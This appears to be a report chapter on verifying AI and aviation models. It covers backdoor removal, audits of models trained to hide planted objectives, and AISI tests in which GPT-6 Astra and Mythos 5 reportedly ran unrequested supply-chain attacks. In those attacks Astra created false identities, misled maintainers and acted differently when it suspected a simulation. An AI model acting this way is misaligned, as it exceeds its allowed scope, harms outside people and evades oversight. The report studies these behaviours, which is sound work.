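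*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments on language models with targeted latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs a model's internal values while training it to behave well. In the models that researchers tried, this removed backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety training, even though they did not use the trigger. But if testers could not find a backdoor before the training, they cannot use the same tests to confirm that it is gone. They have to rely on how well the method removed backdoors planted to test it.

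### Automated auditors for language models

Language models can have unwanted functions even when no attacker has inserted them. A developer can require a model to write working code and refuse to help with weapons, but cannot list everything it should not do, because conversations can be of any length and about any subject. Listing everything is even harder when the model acts as an agent, running programs, sending messages and using the internet to complete a task.

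Developers increasingly use other language models to look for these functions. In Petri, an open-source tool that Fronsdal and colleagues released in 2025, an auditor model starts with a short written scenario, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Another model then grades the transcript. Bloom, which Anthropic released later that year, starts with a description of a single behaviour, writes many scenarios that might provoke it, and measures how often it occurs. Investigator agents, which have more freedom, choose their own questions, form a theory about the model, and test it with whatever tools the researchers supply.

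In the terms used in earlier sections, the auditor generates the tests and the grader is the oracle. The auditor can produce far more varied scenarios than a person would have time to write, but every verdict is subject to the error rates of model judges. The grader also needs a description of what counts as bad behaviour.

### Exercises with a planted objective

To test whether an audit works, researchers need a model with a hidden function they already know about. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They gave it information about 52 such errors, some real and some invented, and trained it not to reveal its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

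Three of the four teams found the hidden function by searching the training data, questioning the model in unusual ways, and examining its internal features. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but did not have its weights or training data, did not find it. One model and four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the difference in access is a plausible reason for the difference in results. Access also matters to a company checking a model it bought from someone else.

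AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, extends the idea to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring excessively to the user, and its developers trained it not to admit the behaviour when asked. An investigator agent examines each model with different sets of tools. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent much, because it failed to use them well or drew the wrong conclusions. The agent did best with tools that used another model to write varied prompts for the model being examined. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a good result on one kind of planted behaviour may be weak evidence about another.

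Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers can describe each planted behaviour in a sentence, and they know when the auditor has found it. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know how many unwanted functions there are, if any.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

An audit may use a few thousand prompts, while a popular model answers billions, so a behaviour that never occurs in the audit can still occur every day in use. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to use the audit's smaller sample to estimate this risk.

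One method estimates the probability that a model will produce a given behaviour in response to each prompt, rather than just recording whether the behaviour occurs. For a specific piece of text, this probability can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, so the method can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling. It then tracks how the largest probability grows as more prompts are added.

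In their model, the negative logarithm of the largest probability that any prompt produces the behaviour falls as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose this largest probability is e⁻¹⁶, or about 1 in 9 million, among 100 prompts and e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000, among 10,000 prompts. The hundredfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the largest probability will be e⁻⁴, or about 1 in 55, among a million prompts and e⁻², or about 1 in 7, among 100 million. Trying each of the first 10,000 prompts once would probably not have produced the behaviour, but the trend suggests that it will appear in use.

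Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and trying to gain power would emerge, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecasts rely on prompts in use coming from the same source as those in the test, and someone must first name the behaviour. They would fail on a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the behaviour's probability on ordinary prompts need not rise gradually towards its probability on the trigger.

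### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against people and organisations outside the tests. AISI had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), in the most severe case Anthropic's model Mythos 5 was asked only to solve a security puzzle but attempted a supply-chain attack on real people. Such an attack inserts malicious code into software that others rely on.

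AISI then built an evaluation to measure how often other models would do the same. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, each with a difficult security challenge, a list of the networks in scope, a record of failed attempts, and internet access that appeared to have been left on by accident. The researchers ran each scenario five times in a version of Petri, mostly with Claude Opus 5 as the auditor, for up to 200 turns. They simulated everything outside the tested model and switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

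Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, whose figure comes from fewer scenarios. Along the way, Astra created false identities and sent misleading messages to the software's maintainers. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

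Part of the problem was an incomplete requirement in the instructions, which listed the networks in scope but did not explicitly exclude the internet. The researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the ten scenarios that had most often led to trouble. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The red-light requirement for driving models had a similar gap, but in the network tests the attacks continued in about 8 percent of runs after the researchers had closed the gap.

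In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs. It always received the same automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval. The model would have scored fairly well on a test that recorded only whether it asked before acting.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In these runs, GPT-6 Astra discussed more often than the two older models whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes cited this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues cannot say how much of the increase between models this explains. Some of the model's evidence for a simulation was wrong. For example, it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably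 real. Recognition can also distort results in the other direction, if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

AISI measured this behaviour because an incident had already revealed it. The researchers described it to the model that wrote the scenarios and told the graders what to look for, so they could measure how often it occurred. Souly and colleagues say they are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind of unwanted behaviour, since they looked for only one. Help Net Security quotes the institute's view that spotting failures that have not occurred in earlier models remains "an urgent and open technical question".

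## What aviation regulators accept, and run-time monitors as a fallback

An aviation authority has to decide whether an aircraft may fly with a trained model on board, whereas AISI measured how often GPT-6 Astra attacked outside its scope and left others to decide what should follow. The software standard that the authority normally relies on calls for confidence that there is no unintended functionality. As of October 2026, Europe's rules for trained models are still proposals, while the FAA has been settling individual cases with the companies concerned.

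### Learning assurance in Europe

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. According to the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the developer must take planned and systematic steps to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, with sufficient generalisation and robustness. Both of these properties concern inputs outside the training data, where unintended behaviour is most likely, although unintended functionality does not appear in the definition.

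In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which guides early applicants but is not a regulation. These are its main objectives for checking a trained model:

| Objective | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| LM-04, LM-14 | A numerical limit on the gap between errors in development and errors in operation, checked on the test set |
| LM-10 | Tests of the trained model against its requirements, with an analysis showing that they cover every requirement |
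| LM-11 | An analysis of how far changes in the training data or the random starting weights alter the result |
| LM-12 | Evidence that disturbances such as sensor noise do not upset the model anywhere in the operational design domain |
| LM-13 | Evidence that the model copes with adverse conditions, such as snow or fog for a camera |

LM-13 comes closest to the second goal of verification. It calls for test cases from a different distribution than the training data, and for "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines as cases that do not come from the requirements but may affect the model's expected behaviour. DO-178C has no equivalent, since every test under it starts from a requirement. EASA suggests that developers search for such inputs with formal methods and add them to the training data. It also warns that changing the data or the training at that stage may invalidate the test set, in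 which case the developer needs a new one.

LM-04 is the hardest objective to meet. EASA gives a formula from statistical learning theory as one way to calculate the limit:

gap < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the limit fails. The complexity of the model's design, d, is the largest number of inputs that models of that design could sort into two classes in every possible way. If d is 10,000, n is 180,000 and δ is 0.05, the limit is 0.45, so a model that errs on 1 percent of its training images might err on 46 percent of images in operation. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion training images.

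EASA acknowledges that for large models such limits are often too loose unless there is an unreasonable amount of data. For now, it suggests using a large separate test set to obtain a limit that does not depend on the model's complexity. A standard inequality, √(ln(1/δ)/2n), gives a limit of 0.007 for 30,000 test images. But both formulas assume that the inputs in operation come from the same source as the data. For the two-neuron network, whose data stop at 0.9, either formula could give a low limit even if the output were wrong for every input above 0.9.

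The data therefore have to cover the operational design domain. EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), which presents a two-year research project on practical ways to meet these objectives, reports "a notable lack of tools" for assessing whether data are complete and representative.

Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's position that it will initially accept no trained model at design assurance level A or B. Issue 02 also excludes models that continue to learn in service.

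### European rules still in preparation

The EU's AI Act is the legal basis for binding rules. The Act applies its requirements for high-risk systems directly to products such as toys. For civil aviation, it mostly leaves the requirements to the industry's own legislation, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. EASA therefore has to write them.

EASA's first proposal was NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025. EASA (2026) describes it as a set of detailed specifications on trustworthiness, written in response to the Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

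The consultation closed in March 2026. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the proposal, and that the second proposal was still to come.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. This version adds reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The technical guidance is moving towards systems with less human supervision before the rules for assistants are final.

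### A draft standard that stops at level C

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept DO-178C, so a developer can follow one standard for both. The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe set up a joint committee in 2019 that is working on an equivalent for machine learning. SAE calls the draft ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service. Developers must first assess what would happen if the function failed, and they cannot use the standard if the effects would require assurance level A or B. The draft excludes information security and human factors, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue.

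Even with the limit at level C, the committee must still address unintended functionality. Conventional software at that level must have tests that execute every statement, which provide some structural evidence. A trained model needs a substitute for that evidence, and the draft relies on controls over the data, the training and the model's measured performance.

Reaching agreement has taken longer than planned. A first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples of how to apply it are due in June 2027.

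Both authorities had reservations about the draft, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA worried that it would come too late to support EASA's rules. The FAA objected that it emphasized the development process over evaluating the deployed model. The FAA wants developers to write requirements for measurable characteristics, such as how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and then show that the deployed system meets them.

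The two-neuron network supports the FAA's objection. Its developer could have documented every step of data collection and training and still delivered a network that returns 6 for x = 1. Evaluating the network at that input would reveal the error. But nobody can evaluate a camera-based network on every image, so a record of where the data came from is still useful. For example, a reviewer who learned that all the images were taken in the morning would know to ask how the network performs in the afternoon.

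### The cruise-level adviser

The FAA has built up its policy from individual projects. When it is unclear how a new technology can comply with existing rules, the agency works out an answer with the applicant and records it in an Issue Paper. In its 2024 roadmap for AI, the FAA favours existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient, and recommends starting with functions whose failure would do little harm.

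Collins Aerospace chose such a function, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. The pilots decide whether to follow the recommendation, so the function has design assurance level D.

Collins first gave the FAA evidence in a white paper, which described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also described how engineers had collected and prepared the data and trained the network, including their tools and settings. It reported tests showing that the network met its accuracy and reliability requirements.

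The FAA and Collins then agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules, and recorded the agreement in an approved Issue Paper. The Issue Paper applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for particular types of equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that being only one part of a larger piece of software did not exempt the network from any of the usual assurance. Cofer, one of the paper's three authors, works at Collins, so the account comes from the applicant's side.

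The agreement shows that a neural network can fit into the existing process, at least at level D. DO-178C requires no structural coverage at that level, so a developer can rely on tests of the requirements without separately showing that the software does nothing else. The case therefore does not establish how a developer would show this for a more critical network.

### Low criticality or low complexity

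Cofer sees two ways for trained models to enter aviation before researchers have solved the general problem. One is to use them in low-criticality systems, such as the cruise-level adviser. Because a failure there would do little harm, the developer treats the network as a black box, tests it against its requirements, and makes no claim about unintended functionality.

The other is low complexity. A network with a few numerical inputs could perform a more critical function if the developer fully justified the claim that it has no unintended functionality, for instance by using Clavière's method or extremely dense testing. A network that reproduces a table of collision-avoidance advice is a good candidate.

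Neither option helps with a camera-based network whose failure could destroy the aircraft. Shrinking the images does not make such a network simple. The runway network in the FAA-sponsored study by Paul and colleagues receives only 8 by 16 brightness values per image, but splitting the range of each value in half would still divide the input space into 2¹²⁸ boxes, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

Some practitioners think there is no need to reinvent assurance for trained models, because engineers verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of how it was built. The committee behind ARP6983 made a related claim in its presentation, that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

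This works well at level D, where DO-178C also relies on behaviour. At level C and above, the standard has never relied on behaviour alone. Tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so developers also use traceability, code reviews and structural coverage to support the claim that the software is sound on the rest. These methods contribute little or nothing for a trained model, so passing the same number of tests justifies less confidence. The practitioners' other criterion, the effect on safety, is more promising because a developer can limit that effect without knowing everything the model might do.

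### A safety argument for a runway system at level A

Paul and colleagues tried to build a complete argument of this kind, using Holloway's Overarching Properties of Intent, Correctness and Innocuity. Their 2026 report does not represent FAA policy. They had already applied the approach to a level D function and wanted a harder case, so they assumed a level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown.

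The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own subsystem of an input filter and a network. The filter blocks images unlike the training data, and the network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates and sends steering instructions to the autopilot.

The researchers took their data and networks from earlier work with a flight simulator, which had recorded one type of aircraft on one runway. The table shows the mean squared error for three of the networks, added over the two outputs:

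| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning images | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night images | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Including night images in the training data greatly reduces the error at night, but even the network trained on all the data has an error four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. More complete data alone would not make this network equally reliable throughout its domain.

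Innocuity was the hardest property to argue for. Holloway's definition concerns any part of the product that the requirements do not call for, and nobody can generally identify such parts in a network. Paul and colleagues therefore argue from failures. Safety engineers list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect. The developer then shows that a requirement deals with each one, either in the component or in a system that uses its output. If the list is complete and every requirement works, no part of the network can have an unacceptable effect.

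The conclusion follows if the list is complete, but the researchers admit that completeness is hard to prove mathematically. They also accept that the network may give a wrong answer on a valid input it was not trained on, and that no requirement on the network can rule this out. The flight management system has to catch that error. In their example, it must announce a failure when the estimates from all three subsystems disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

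That check would catch a fault that affects the three subsystems differently, such as dirt on the lenses. It is less suited to errors that come from shared training data. All three cameras face the same night conditions, and networks trained on the same images may well make similar mistakes and agree. D'Amour and colleagues found a large overlap in mistakes even between image classifiers that started from different random weights. The check as worded also requires all three subsystems to disagree, so it would miss a case where two agree on a wrong position.

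The report sets out what a developer would have to demonstrate, but not how. For a network at level A, the hard part is producing the missing evidence. But the argument shows where a developer can stop depending on the network by putting a protective requirement on another component.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

A run-time monitor is a separate check that watches the system in operation and switches to a safe fallback when something looks wrong. The network's commands reach the aircraft through a switch that the monitor controls. Engineers can build the monitor, the switch and the fallback as conventional software, verify them with requirements-based tests and structural coverage, and rely on them to contain the network's errors.

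Suppose that the edge of the runway is 22 metres from the centre line, that the aircraft can drift sideways at up to 3 metres a second, and that the fallback needs 4 seconds to stop the drift. The aircraft may then move another 3 × 4 = 12 metres after the handover, so the monitor has to act by the time it is 22 − 12 = 10 metres from the centre line:

```
if distance_from_centre >= 10 then use fallback;
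```

The distance has to come from a source other than the network, such as satellite positioning. If that source can be wrong by a metre, the limit becomes 9 metres. A tester can check this line as easily as the altitude alert, using values just below, on and just above the limit. If the assumptions about drift and stopping time hold, the monitor keeps the aircraft on the runway whether the drift comes from unfamiliar light, a planted trigger, a gust of wind or another cause.

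Cofer and his colleagues demonstrated such an architecture with a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. This was the same network they had deliberately trained on too narrow a set of images, and the monitors kept the aircraft safe despite the network's errors. They also used run-time monitoring in flight, with a collision-avoidance network. The demonstrations show that the architecture can contain errors of the kinds its designers prepared for. They were too short to establish a very low failure rate, and testing long enough to do so would run into the limits that Butler and Finelli calculated.

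A monitor limits the effect of unintended behaviour without finding it. A network that always puts the aircraft 5 metres too far left would never trigger the handover in the example. Adding a monitor also does not automatically reduce the evidence that the network needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level of assurance for a model simply because it is part of a larger system.

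### When the monitor has to be as clever as the model

Developers can trust the monitor more than the network only if the monitor is much simpler. A distance check is simple because another sensor supplies the distance. If the monitor had to check the network's estimate using the camera image, it would have to solve the same problem as the network and would probably need a network of its own, which developers would also have to verify.

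This also limits the choice of functions. If satellite positioning were always accurate enough to steer the aircraft, there would be little need for the camera. The arrangement makes most sense when the independent source is good enough to detect danger but too coarse or too slow to perform the function itself.

Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 percent of those errors. One landing in 100,000 would then go wrong without a handover. Reducing this to one in a billion would require a monitor that misses no more than one dangerous error in a million. Showing this by statistical testing would take about 3 million dangerous errors, so the developer has to establish it by examining the monitor's logic and the accuracy of its sensors. That is feasible if the monitor makes a single comparison, but not if it is a second neural network.

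### When the fallback is dangerous too

A taxiing aircraft has an obvious fallback, which is to brake and stop. The cruise-level adviser has an even easier one, since pilots can choose an altitude without it. But an aircraft about to collide with another cannot stop in the air, and switching off its avoidance system might be the worst possible response.

In their hazard assessment, Paul and colleagues classify loss of steering on the runway as catastrophic, just like incorrect steering. Their input filter prevents the network from acting on an unfamiliar image, but the subsystem then produces no estimate. If fog made all three filters reject their images at once, the system could no longer steer the aircraft. The filters therefore make the aircraft safer only if something else can steer it when this happens.

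Unnecessary handovers matter for the same reason. Suppose the monitor in the numerical example also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of landings on which the network is right. The fallback would then take over on about 1.1 percent of all landings, and about ten in eleven of those handovers would be unnecessary. If the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses, it would cause a failure on about one landing in 900,000. The developer could make the monitor less sensitive to reduce unnecessary handovers, but it would then miss more real errors.

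### New conditions that look familiar

Some monitors check the inputs instead of the aircraft's position. They estimate how much an input differs from the training data and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. This can give a warning before the network has steered the aircraft. But it assumes that the inputs on which the network fails also look unusual.

The small network from earlier sections, in the version with a spike between 0.44 and 0.46, shows how this assumption can fail. Suppose that one monitor stops any output outside the range from 0 to 1, and another stops any input above 0.9, where the training data end:

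| x | Output | Error | Output monitor | Input monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.445 | 0.945 | 0.5 | passes | passes |
| 0.45 | 1.45 | 1 | stops | passes |
| 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.05 | passes | stops |
| 0.95 | 3.45 | 2.5 | stops | stops |

Together, the monitors catch three of the four errors. They miss the one at 0.445 because its input is ordinary and its output is plausible. To narrow the permitted range of outputs, a developer would need to know more about the right answer for each input.

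Real scenes can mislead a detector in the same way. If workers have removed a lane marking, the road may still look much like any other, so a detector that compares whole images may not flag it, even though the missing line changes what the lane-keeping system should do. Conversely, a detector can rate an image as very unusual because its background is slightly lighter, even when that makes no difference to the answer.

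The automatic filters in Riccio and Tonella's study rejected some readable digits and accepted some meaningless photographs. Those filters checked test images on the ground, while a detector in an aircraft must usually decide within a fraction of a second.

Paul and colleagues note that, without more information than the training data contain, it is usually impossible to tell at run time whether the output for a new input is correct. The extra information can come from another sensor, a physical limit or a person. If none of these is available, run-time monitoring has the same oracle problem as testing.

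Records from operation can still help developers. EASA's guidance calls for recording data so that companies can monitor safety in service and investigate accidents. If engineers examine each handover, they may find a condition that nobody had listed, write a requirement for it and add a test. But they would learn of the condition only after an aircraft had encountered it, and errors that no monitor detected would be the hardest to find in the records.
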